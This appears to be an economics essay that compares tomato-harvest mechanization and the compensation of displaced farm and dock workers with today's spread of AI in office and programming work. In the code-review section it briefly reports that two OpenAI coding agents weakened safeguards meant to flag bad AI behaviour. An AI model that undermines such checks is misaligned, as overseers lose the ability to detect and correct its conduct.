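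Around 1970, researchers told the Department of Labor that farms would soon need no seasonal workers and urged the government to train those workers for other jobs, according to Martin's 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies. The department started a programme for migrant workers in 1971 and spent about $25.6 million on it over four years. In 1973 Congress reserved part of a federal training budget for migrant and seasonal farm workers. The organizations that ran the programmes later sued to get the full amount, and won in 1977.

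The programmes helped about 245,000 people in the 1977 fiscal year. Some 218,000 of them got support such as health care, food, legal aid and child care, while only 26,600 got classroom training, on-the-job training or work experience. Around 16,000 people entered jobs, or 6.5 percent of everyone served. If all of them came from the group that got training or work experience, 60 percent of that group found work.

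Many of the workers who found jobs may not have kept them. Federal auditors examined the 1975 programme of one organization in North Carolina, which had placed people in jobs that should have lasted more than 150 days. 49 percent left within 90 days, although the Department of Labor expected 75 percent to stay at least that long. One organization can't represent the 59 that had grants by 1979. Some of the people who found jobs would also have found them without training, and Pederson and Dahl cite no comparison with similar workers who got none.

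State employment offices had made it harder for farm workers to leave the fields. In 1973 a federal court found that these offices had denied minority farm workers testing, counselling and training, and had sent workers to growers who broke minimum-wage and child-labour laws. After the court ordered changes, the share of migrant applicants who received counselling rose from 2.9 percent in 1976 to 5.5 percent in 1978. Even then, the offices referred 44 percent of migrant applicants to farm jobs and 17 percent to other work.

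The programmes were also small for the changes they had to deal with. Machines harvested roughly 25 percent of Ohio's tomatoes in 1978 and close to 80 percent in 1979. By one estimate, this eliminated up to 14,000 jobs, almost the number of people the national programme had helped into work in 1977. Many of the pickers were Texans who left home in spring, picked cherries in Michigan and then tomatoes in Ohio, and returned for the peanut or soybean harvest. Without several weeks of work in Ohio, the journey might no longer be worthwhile.

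### Whom would a compensation fund have paid?

In most of Europe in the 1970s, nearly all workers who lost their jobs were entitled to notice and severance pay, and often to retraining. In the United States, help depended on why the job had disappeared. *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* (Martin and Hall, 1978) describes federal programmes that helped people displaced by imports, railway reorganization, park expansion or environmental rules. Some unions had negotiated help for workers displaced by machines, but farm workers had neither kind of protection.

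Martin and Hall report that in the year after losing a job, displaced workers in general often earned only 50 to 75 percent of what they had earned the year before. Women, minorities, older people and those with few skills lost the most. Many of the tomato sorters belonged to more than one of these groups.

A fund for displaced workers was hard to design, however. About 700,000 people did some paid farm work in California each year, and the vast majority worked fewer than ten days. Requiring more days than that would exclude most of the workforce, while a lower requirement would give people a reason to do a few days of farm work just to qualify. Martin and Hall add that most farm workers had several sources of income, so mechanizing a single harvest cost them only part of their income.

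This objection is serious if everyone is paid the same amount, but weaker if people are paid according to the work they had lost. *Alien Workers and Agriculture* (Martin and Mines, 1983) cites a 1979 national survey in which only 29 percent of farm workers called farm work their main activity, but that group did 73 percent of the work. A fund that paid for each week of past work would have sent most of its money to these workers, and a student who had picked fruit for five days would have had little reason to apply. The federal training programmes already used a similar rule. Applicants had to depend mainly on seasonal farm work and to have done at least 25 days of it or earned $400 from it in the previous two years.

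Proving who had done the work would have been harder. Some growers told Martin and Mines that they hired 200 people in a month to keep a crew of 20, and many workers were paid through contractors. The same problem arose after 1986, when Congress offered legal status to unauthorized immigrants who could show 90 days of farm work. Corrupt contractors sold false proof, and officials failed to detect many of the people who used it.

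Martin and Hall also considered who should pay. The university arguably owed the workers something if it had caused the displacement, while general help for people out of work was easier to justify if society at large had gained. They noted that most specialists preferred general help because it was often more efficient and treated people in similar situations alike. Kim and colleagues estimated that shoppers received about two thirds of the gains from the tomato harvester, which supports using general taxes. Unemployment insurance comes closest to general help, although a payroll tax on employers funds it instead of general taxes.

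### What dockworkers got for accepting machines

West Coast dockworkers had negotiated a settlement over mechanization before the tomato harvester reached the market. On 18 October 1960 the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union signed the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association. Until then, union rules had limited the size of loads, set the number of men in each gang and sometimes required crews to handle the same cargo more than once. The union gave up many of these rules, so employers could use labour-saving machines and hire only the men they needed, as long as they did not overload individual workers.

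In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, in addition to $1.5 million that had already accumulated. The total was $29 million. The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) reprints the two sides' joint explanation of how it would work. The men's "share of the machine" was $3 million a year, for early retirement and for disability and death benefits. The other $2 million a year was the price of the old working rules and could pay for a wage guarantee. A fully registered dockworker could expect the following:

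| Situation | What he received |
|---|---|
| Retired early by choice, at 62 | $220 a month until 65, then $115 plus Social Security |
| Kept working until normal retirement | A lump sum of $7,920, equal to 36 months at $220 |
| Had to retire early because work was scarce | $320 a month |
| Had too little work because of machines | Pay for 35 hours a week, or $111.65 in 1963 |
| Became disabled after 25 years of service | $7,920 and a full pension |

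The employers also promised not to lay anyone off. They could promise this because the two sides had stopped registering new men in 1958, and death and retirement removed about 4 percent of the workforce each year. Early retirement would speed this up. The wage guarantee would apply only if work still ran short, and it did not cover shortages caused by a slump in trade. If the fund ran out of money, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion, and strikes in breach of the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

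The agreement protected only men who were "present fully registered" when the union signed it. Men who registered later got none of the money for the working rules, because they had not been party to the bargain. The two sides also agreed to give casual workers less work so that registered men could keep theirs, and nobody compensated the casual workers for the work they lost. Such a rule would have excluded most tomato pickers, because they came for one season at a time.

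Employers paid the dockworkers because they needed the union's consent to change the work. They signed as a group for the whole coast, so paying put none of them at a disadvantage. Tomato growers needed consent from their canners to mechanize, but not from their pickers. A bracero who refused to cooperate could be quickly sent back to Mexico, and local pickers had no legal right to bargain. By the time tomato workers voted for unions in 1975, growers already owned the harvesters and could buy electronic sorters without asking anyone.

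Growers could have afforded something similar. About 5,500 local people picked tomatoes in 1964. At the 1965 wage, each would have earned about $620 in a season of seven and a half fifty-hour weeks, so replacing all their earnings would have cost $3.4 million a year. That is about a dollar a ton on the 1970 crop, and the harvester saved growers $5.41 to $7.47 a ton.

The dockworkers' agreement did not protect them permanently, because shipping containers reduced the work much further. *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1974) describes what followed. In 1971 about 15,000 dockworkers began a strike, mostly over containers, that closed the West Coast ports for a total of 134 days. The new contract guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week. It also guaranteed 18 hours to a second group of registered workers, whom the earlier agreement had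 left out. Employers limited their liability to $5.2 million a year. They planned to cover part of it with a tax on containers that other workers had packed near the ports, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal. The next contract, in 1973, kept the guarantee and allowed the registered workforce to shrink only as men left. The contract terms don't show how much men eventually received, but the union was strong enough to renegotiate when the technology changed.

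### New immigration after the 1960s

Farm workers faced new competition from undocumented immigrants as well as from machines. Former braceros who had settled in the United States told friends and relatives about jobs and how to cross the border, and people from more and more Mexican villages followed them.

Martin and Mines describe the workers who picked fresh tomatoes by hand near San Diego. In the early 1970s most were Mexicans with green cards who commuted across the border. By the end of the decade the industry had moved to the north of the county, and all 5,000 harvest workers there were undocumented. Many came from Oaxaca, one of Mexico's poorest regions, and they lived in the open fields. Growers paid them the minimum wage but often asked for extra "volunteer" hours. Almost all of them had the same invented Social Security number, all zeros, so they had little chance of ever claiming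 benefits.

Other workers kept their gains. In Ventura County, where lemon growers had built up steady crews, about half of the citrus pickers had union contracts in the early 1980s and probably less than a third were undocumented.

Martin explains that illegal immigration also weakened strikes, because growers could usually find enough undocumented workers to save part of the crop. The smaller harvest then sold at a higher price. The lettuce strike of 1979–80 is estimated to have tripled growers' prices and doubled their revenue. Still, immigration did not prevent large raises where unions had contracts, since pay for unionized vegetable workers doubled while immigrants were arriving. Farmworkers' advocates also complained that the state board enforcing the 1975 law investigated growers too timidly and collected few penalties.

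Congress tried to improve farm workers' position in 1986 by giving legal status to 1.1 million of them. Supporters expected these workers to demand better pay, but many left farm work and new unauthorized immigrants replaced them, according to Martin's report for the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration. Farm workers' hourly earnings stayed at about half of other workers' until the recession of 2008–09. They reached almost 60 percent by 2019, after illegal migration from Mexico had slowed. State minimum wages and demand for fresh produce were also rising, so the slowdown explains only part of the increase.

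Judging by the bracero evidence, new arrivals probably held down pay mainly in crops that growers could not mechanize, such as strawberries and fresh tomatoes.

Immigration probably weakened unemployment insurance as well. States can refuse benefits because of a person's immigration status. In the 1983 survey, two thirds of California's farm workers were drawing benefits, and more than two thirds of the immigrants had green cards, although some were forged. The unauthorized workers who now make up about half of the crop workforce generally can't collect benefits if a machine replaces them, even if their employers pay unemployment tax on their wages.

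## What is driving AI into office work?

Tomato growers bought harvesters quickly because a change in the law took away most of their pickers. Many employers now say they can't find enough skilled people, though they haven't lost their office workers the way the growers lost their pickers. If a shortage is driving the spread of AI, the firms and countries where skilled labour is scarcest should use it most. The other likely cause is price, since a machine that becomes cheap enough will pay for itself even where workers are easy to find.

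### Firms that cannot fill their vacancies

The closest test of whether unfilled jobs lead firms to adopt AI comes from Germany. *Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) counts the vacancies that 2,973 firms had failed to fill as planned in 2017, then checks which firms adopted AI soon afterwards. Of the firms with unfilled vacancies, 4.2 percent did so, compared with 2.1 percent of the rest. The paper estimates that an average firm with no unfilled vacancies had a 2.4 percent chance of adopting AI, and that five unfilled vacancies added 2.2 percentage points.

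Nearly all of this effect came from firms looking for graduates, especially in science, engineering, mathematics and computing. Firms that couldn't fill vacancies requiring no degree were no more likely to adopt AI than firms that could.

A firm's plan to use AI can itself cause a shortage, if the firm advertises for engineers and fails to find them. Carioli and colleagues therefore used only the part of each firm's shortage that they could predict from local conditions, such as how many people worked for bankrupt firms in the district. The estimated effect roughly doubled. But they also used the number of vacancies at similar firms nearby, and an industry that is hiring throughout a district may be investing in AI there anyway. The sample is also small, with about 46 adopters among the firms with a shortage and 40 among the others. Surveys up to 2025 gave a similar result, with any shortage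 in 2017 raising the chance of later AI use by about four percentage points.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) covers 5,414 firms that employ 38 percent of programmers in the United States. Firms that were early to adopt GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had been hiring more people before its launch and had larger, older and more technical workforces. A firm that hires a lot is more likely to run short of programmers, but it also has more programmers who can use the tool. The timing of adoption also depended partly on when a firm was due to review its software purchases, which is unrelated to labour.

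Firms also seem to use AI more where workers are expensive. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) studied settings that programmers had published on the code-sharing site GitHub to measure the use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools. It found more use in better-paid occupations, except among those that require a master's degree or more. But whether current tools could do an occupation's tasks explained 44 percent of the differences in use, while wages and education together explained 35 percent. Technology also limited mechanization in 1965, when lettuce and strawberry growers lacked a machine that could do the work well enough.

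### Ageing workforces

If a shortage of workers is the main cause of automation, retirement should encourage it, even though it removes workers slowly. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested this across 24 industries in 15 European Union countries from 2021 to 2025. They found that AI use was highest in industries with a larger share of workers aged 25 to 49. It was lower in industries with many workers under 25 and, though the evidence is weaker, in those with many over 50. Age mattered much less in the industries whose tasks AI could do best.

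Singapore has an ageing workforce and a persistent labour shortage. Its Manpower Research and Statistics Department surveyed 2,560 private employers in early 2026 and found that most had not adopted AI. Many adopters were still planning or running trials.

A shortage of skills can also slow adoption. By 2025, the European industries that used AI less had more firms saying they lacked suitable data or expertise, had incompatible systems or saw no use for it. This may be consistent with the German results, since a firm that can't hire engineers has more reason to want AI but still needs some people who can make it work. Tomato growers also needed mechanics, though far fewer of them than pickers.

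### The visa fee

The closest office equivalent to ending the bracero programme is the American government's attempt to make the H-1B, a visa for skilled foreign workers, much more expensive. It introduced a $100,000 fee in September 2025, which a court later blocked. In August 2026 it proposed a charge of about $103,000, according to *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A month later it also renewed the earlier fee, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, which favours freer immigration.

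The visa fee can't have started the move to AI, because firms were using AI before 2025. It might speed up the move, but it is too early to tell. Employers responded to earlier visa limits partly by moving work abroad. Fortune (2025) describes research by Britta Glennon, a Wharton management professor, who found that each visa refusal led American multinationals to hire 0.4 more people abroad. The most international firms hired 0.9 more, replacing nearly every worker they were refused, so they had little reason to automate the job. Canners similarly turned to Taiwan for white asparagus, and programming is easier to move abroad than a crop.

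### What an AI answer costs

Price no longer seems to keep European firms from using AI. Between 2021 and 2024, industries where more firms called AI too expensive used it less, but by 2025 Cette and colleagues no longer found this link. They suggest that AI companies may be selling below cost to win customers.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model could get 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later another model did as well for $0.0004. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new and slows to about fivefold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives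 a lower estimate of five to ten times a year, and finds that the newest models have become more expensive to run.

To compare this with a wage, suppose a worker costs an employer $60 an hour and needs ten minutes to answer one of these questions. Suppose also that when AI answers first, the worker spends three minutes checking each answer, finds every mistake and redoes the quarter of answers that are wrong. The last column shows the result if pay fell by half.

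| Cost per question | January 2025 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026, half the wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker alone | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| AI model | $0.30 | $0.0004 | $0.0004 |
| Checking | $3.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Redoing wrong answers | $2.50 | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Total with AI | $5.80 | $5.50 | $2.75 |
| Saving | $4.20 | $4.50 | $2.25 |

The employer in this example would have saved money with AI in January 2025, even without a shortage of workers. The huge drop in AI prices since then adds only 30 cents to the saving, because almost all the remaining cost is the worker's time. Accuracy matters far more than the price of AI. A model that was wrong once in twenty answers would bring the total down to $3.50. If checking took eight minutes, using AI would cost more than doing without it. Real office work can also be harder to hand over to AI than exam questions. According to Epoch AI's *Our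 latest work*, none of the six models the research group tested on its own staff's tasks in November 2026 met the standard it expects of an employee.

The falling price matters more for long tasks that use a lot of computing. Suppose an AI agent can do such a task reliably but costs ten times as much as a worker. If its price falls 13-fold a year, it will match the worker's cost in about 11 months, or in 17 months if the price falls fivefold. If the price stayed the same and wages rose 4 percent a year, the two costs would take almost 60 years to match.

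The price of the tomato harvester was not falling as fast as the price of AI is now, so a sudden rise in wages, like the 26 percent jump of 1965, made a large difference to growers choosing between the machine and pickers. If the price of AI falls 13-fold in a year, it shifts by as much relative to wages in about a month. AI can therefore become the cheaper choice for office employers even if they don't lose their workers, provided it can do the task.

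Part of the fall in prices may be temporary if AI companies are selling at a loss. But selling at half of cost would explain only a twofold drop, and prices have fallen several hundredfold.

### Could cheaper labour slow AI down?

San suggests that AI may limit itself, because displacing workers makes labour cheaper, which leaves less reason to automate further. He argues that this would limit both AI's long-run growth and the unemployment it causes.

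There is little sign of this in wages so far. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. It found that they hired fewer people than their earlier growth would have predicted, but it found no effect on wages. The firms that shrank employ too few people to affect the national labour market, so this is only weak evidence against San's mechanism. That mechanism could also work without a fall in wages. If unfilled vacancies lead firms to adopt AI, as the German study suggests, AI that makes vacancies easier to fill should weaken that motive.

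The table shows how lower wages might affect the decision to use AI. When the wage halves, AI still saves 45 percent of the cost, because checking and redoing the answers become cheaper too. But the saving in dollars halves, so a firm would take twice as long to recover what it spent on reorganizing its work around AI. Lower wages could therefore delay adoption where that expense is large. For a task that AI can do with little checking, the effect would soon disappear, because the price of AI also halves in a little over three months if it falls 13-fold a year.

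AI is also a general-purpose technology, whereas a tomato harvester is useful for one crop. If tomato pickers' pay falls, the market for tomato harvesters shrinks. A company that sells the same AI model to software firms, insurers and call centres loses little when pay falls in one occupation. San's mechanism would be stronger if AI displaced people in many occupations at once, because wages could then fall across most of the company's market.

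The mechanism also assumes that AI replaces labour, as the harvester did. Some office AI instead complements labour, like the fertiliser in San's example. A coding assistant needs a programmer to use it, so more programmers mean more customers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Most of these firms had evidently not replaced many people with it. If agents come to do whole jobs, San's argument will apply to more AI, but its price may have fallen much further by then.

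### Private money and public influence

Sales of tomato harvesters in the 1960s totalled less than $40 million, or roughly $400 million in today's money, which helps explain why a public university had to develop the machine. A large AI data centre, drawing one gigawatt of power, costs about a hundred times as much. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. Companies can raise such sums because investors expect them to sell the same models to almost every kind of office.

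Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, it spends as much in about three days as the University of California's farm-research programme spent in a year in the late 1980s, after adjusting for inflation. Universities can't pay for computing on this scale, though they can still do important research on AI.

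The public has less control over AI research than it had over the harvester. Conditions on small federal grants could have affected much of the university's farm research, but a company with billions of dollars from investors and customers can turn down a grant if it dislikes the terms. Governments can still use grants for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as studying what happens to displaced workers. They can also pay for computing power so that university researchers can build and test their own models, although matching the companies would cost tens of billions of dollars at current prices.

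Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy, much as canners specified which tomatoes they would accept. But canners bought almost the whole crop, while a government agency is only one of an AI company's many customers. The agency therefore has more influence over how its own offices use AI than over what the company develops.

Regulation affects private companies whether or not they take public money. Cette and colleagues found that industries with high staff turnover used less AI in countries where the law made it harder to hire and fire people. Stricter rules on digital markets were also associated with less AI use, but the rules varied too little between countries for this to be more than suggestive. Cette and colleagues see these effects as drawbacks because they want Europe to adopt AI faster, but a government that wanted to give workers more time to adjust might see them as advantages.

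Governments can also change the cost of AI through tax. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on an AI subscription, which slightly favours using AI. Taxing AI would reduce that advantage, but AI prices are falling 13-fold a year, so even a tax that doubled the price would delay adoption by only about three months. It would probably be more useful for raising money than for slowing adoption.

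## How is office work being changed so that AI can do it?

Cheap AI helps an employer only if it can do the work. Machines could pick tomatoes only after breeders had produced a new plant, growers had changed how they farmed and canners had agreed to take rougher fruit. Programming is the best place to look for similar changes in office work, because AI tools spread there early and programmers record almost every step of their work.

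### Preparing software for AI agents

Programmers keep a program's code in a shared code base, with a record of every change. They usually also write automatic tests, small programs that check whether the main one still gives the right results. An AI agent can use these tests to find its own mistakes. It changes the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until the tests pass. Many teams now add a file of instructions for agents, which explains how to run the tests, which conventions to follow and which parts of the code to leave alone.

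This is much less work than Hanna's twenty years of breeding. Long before AI, programmers were writing tests to catch their own mistakes and recording changes so they could work in teams, so most of the redesign was already done when agents arrived.

How a company organizes its code also seems to matter. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring programmers' work, studied 20 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from 200,000 programmers at 1,000 companies. ZenML's *Large-Scale Analysis of AI Coding Tool Adoption and Productivity Impact* (2025) reports that companies that fully adopted AI tools got through about twice as many pull requests, but that the architecture of their code also affected the results. An agent presumably does better when everything it needs is in one place than when the code is scattered over many projects and only the staff know how they connect.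 A company could reorganize its code for that reason, much as tomato growers moved to flatter land.

AI agents can also do some of this preparation themselves, whereas people had to breed tomatoes that the harvester could pick. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that Google's programmers and agents together finished a complex code migration (moving software to a new system) six times faster than a year earlier.

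### More code, but not much more software

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to its filing to sell shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 75 percent in April 2026. AI probably writes less of the code at other companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey in which 1,149 programmers and their managers estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with 42 percent of their code in 2025.

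AI may not do most of the work even when it writes most of the code. Google's engineers still review AI-written code before approving it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude led a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision.

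Three economists at MIT and the Wharton School followed the extra code through to the finished product. Their study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, covers more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and compares those who began using AI tools with similar programmers who had not. MIT Sloan lists the stages that code goes through. A programmer writes lines, organizes them into files, saves a set of changes (a commit) and submits a pull request for review. If colleagues accept it, the team merges it into the project and eventually releases a new version. The increases shrink along the way:

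| Measure | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete and interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +40% | +140% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code with the programmer. Programmers who used both wrote 8.4 times as much code but released only 1.2 times as many versions, so they wrote about seven times as many lines per release.

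The study explains this by the elasticity of substitution, the measure that Clemens and colleagues set at 1.6 for farms. Between what AI produces and the human work that comes after it, the estimate is only 0.25, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a lack of the other. To see what this implies, suppose that code and human checking matter equally at the start and that the amount of checking stays the same. If the amount of code is multiplied by *C*, output is multiplied by

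((*C*⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code then raises output by 21 percent. Writing 8.4 times as much raises it by 26 percent, and any further increase in code, however large, adds very little. With the farm figure of 1.6, the same 8.4-fold increase would more than triple output.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern inside 718 firms. According to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), firms wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests after they introduced coding agents, but the speed at which they completed the tasks and features on their lists did not change significantly. The rise in code is much smaller than in the GitHub study, probably because it is an average for whole firms, including programmers who hardly used the agents. The doubling that Jellyfish found is consistent with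 this, since a team can submit twice as many pull requests without finishing more work.

Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code therefore doesn't mean that its engineers get 45 times as much done. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the historical rate. The Rundown AI, which reported the figure, gives a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence. Nearly doubling the pace of improvement would still be a far larger gain than the Harvard study found in ordinary firms.

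### Which research tasks agents can finish

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish a task that one of the company's researchers has given them, without anybody stepping in:

| Task | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% |
| Any task that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Any task that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
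| Writing the code that runs finished models | – | 25% |

An agent's success rate determines how much time is worth spending on checking its work. If failed attempts are useless, giving an agent a task that would take a person three hours saves time only when checking takes less than three hours multiplied by the success rate. That limit is almost two and a half hours at a 79 percent success rate but only 45 minutes at 25 percent. In practice, people can often use part of a failed attempt, so these limits are too strict.

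OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Better models may therefore explain only part of the rise since March. Learning which tasks to hand over is also a way of adapting work to the machine.

### The people who check AI's code

Programmers who review AI's code do work much like that of the sorters on the harvester, and this work is growing. In the Harvard study, the time between submitting a pull request and merging it rose by 49 percent after firms introduced agents. Reviewers wrote 35 percent more comments on each request and asked for changes almost twice as often. The share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14 percent.

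*Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026) reports that pull requests did not get longer, which suggests that the drafts were worse. Some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would have led reviewers to send back more code even if it was no worse than before.

One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that "code review was still the bottleneck." Only one senior engineer could approve changes to the project, and could look at the junior's work about once a week. Nearly the opposite happened in the fields, where growers paid sorters less than pickers. There is little sign that firms have created a separate group of lower-paid code reviewers. They have given the work to existing employees, and where only a senior engineer can approve a change, reviewing takes up some of the firm's most expensive time. Reviewing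 code is also harder to learn than spotting green tomatoes, because a reviewer has to understand what the code will do. Firms may eventually separate out the simpler checks and pay less for them.

Reviewers may also have to keep up with the machine, as sorters did. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent four hours a day checking would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of those hours produce nothing anyone needs to read, but nobody could check all of the work as closely as a colleague's.

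OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' judgement. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months.

### Can AI do the checking too?

AI code review may be about as far along as the electronic tomato sorter was in 1976, when the sorter handled only a small part of the crop. By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms in the Harvard study used AI code review in some form, but AI wrote only 23.3 percent of the review comments.

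Jellyfish tested an AI reviewer on 18 of its own engineers and found that they got through more than twice as many pull requests. They did not write more code, so the average request must have been less than half as long. Small changes are easier to check, so the engineers seem to have reshaped their work to suit the reviewer. The test was small and Jellyfish sells to software firms, though it warns that more pull requests don't automatically mean more productivity.

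People at Anthropic were still short of time to check code in mid-2026. Fiona Fung, an engineering director for the company's coding agent, said in June that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, she named verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks.

An AI model that reviews code from a similar model may overlook the same errors. The electronic sorter did not have this weakness, because it judged tomatoes by colour and its mistakes were unrelated to the harvester's. Agents can also interfere with the checks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

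Mathematicians can check part of their work more dependably by writing proofs in a formal language that lets a program verify every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released formal versions with many of its AI-generated results. Formal proof is probably the closest equivalent in cognitive work to Hanna's tomato, since people have changed the form of the product to suit a machine. The program can't check whether a theorem is interesting, just as the electronic sorter couldn't detect rot. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

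### Do buyers accept rougher work?

Software firms don't seem to have relaxed their standards as the canners did, since their reviewers send back more code than before.

Customers have not shown much interest in the extra software either. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found that the number of new apps grew faster after mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But across four app stores, total use of new apps in the three months after release did not increase. Most of the additional apps had almost no users, which may be because they were poor or because people didn't find them.

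Firms may be more tolerant of rough code in tools that only their own staff use. A prototype that a team plans to throw away, for example, doesn't need to be tidy.

### One machine for many tasks

A tomato harvester could not pick lettuce. Each new crop needed its own machine, often a plant variety to suit it, and years of research to find out whether the two would work together. A general AI model, by contrast, can move between tasks with little more than new instructions. OpenAI's researchers, for example, use agents both to monitor training runs and to write code.

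A general model also reduces the need to standardize the work. Older software could process an insurance claim only if somebody had entered it in the right boxes, but a model can read the customer's letter. Call centres used scripts and telephone menus long before AI, partly to make requests more uniform. A model that understands ordinary speech may let them drop some of these. Such work may not need to be redesigned for AI in the way that tomatoes were bred to suit the harvesting machine.

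An improved AI model is available for thousands of kinds of work on the day of its release. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to spread through offices faster than machines spread through California's crops. Tomato growers had a harvester in 1961, but lettuce growers still didn't use one twenty years later.

The model won't be equally good at every task, as the range from 25 to 79 percent at OpenAI shows. It also needs access to the firm's records and permission to act on them, so a firm with unsuitable data or incompatible systems still has some preparation to do.

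Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly. But AI could speed up drug discovery, for example, without shortening the clinical trials that follow, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out AI research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

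The evidence from ordinary software firms supports them so far, because code increased much more than finished work. That may change, since agents' success on the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled between March and October 2026, and the studies of ordinary firms mostly describe earlier and weaker tools. Tomato yields also fell in the first years of the harvester, before breeders and growers solved the problems.

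The gap on open-ended work may be closing too. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026, the company's researchers said that people had come up with them, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next version. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

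A software firm also has an advantage over the tomato growers, who needed the canners' consent. It employs both the people who write the code and the people who review it, so it can change the review process on its own and keep the savings. Organizations will probably change more slowly where outsiders have to approve the work, as regulators do for new drugs.

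## Who is paying for AI substitution so far?

The people most likely to have lost work to AI so far are young Americans who were not hired in the first place. Employers have hired fewer of them in the occupations where AI can do the most, while keeping nearly all their existing staff. Tomato growers who bought harvesters also avoided hiring new pickers, and of all the people who lost work to the harvester, those never hired were the hardest to count.

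National totals show little sign of job losses from AI. Unemployment has risen among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than among those in the least exposed, according to the Stanford research institute SIEPR. The losses appear only in studies that separate workers by age and occupation.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows a fixed group of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by "exposure," roughly the share of their tasks that a language model could do or greatly speed up, and splits the ranking into five groups.

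Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew about 10 percent from November 2022 to June 2026.

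The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in the most exposed occupations, by at least as much as in the least exposed ones.

A loss of this size hardly affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If employment among those young workers had grown by another 21 percentage points, total employment would have been about 1.2 percent higher at most. Employment in the whole sample grew by 6 percent.

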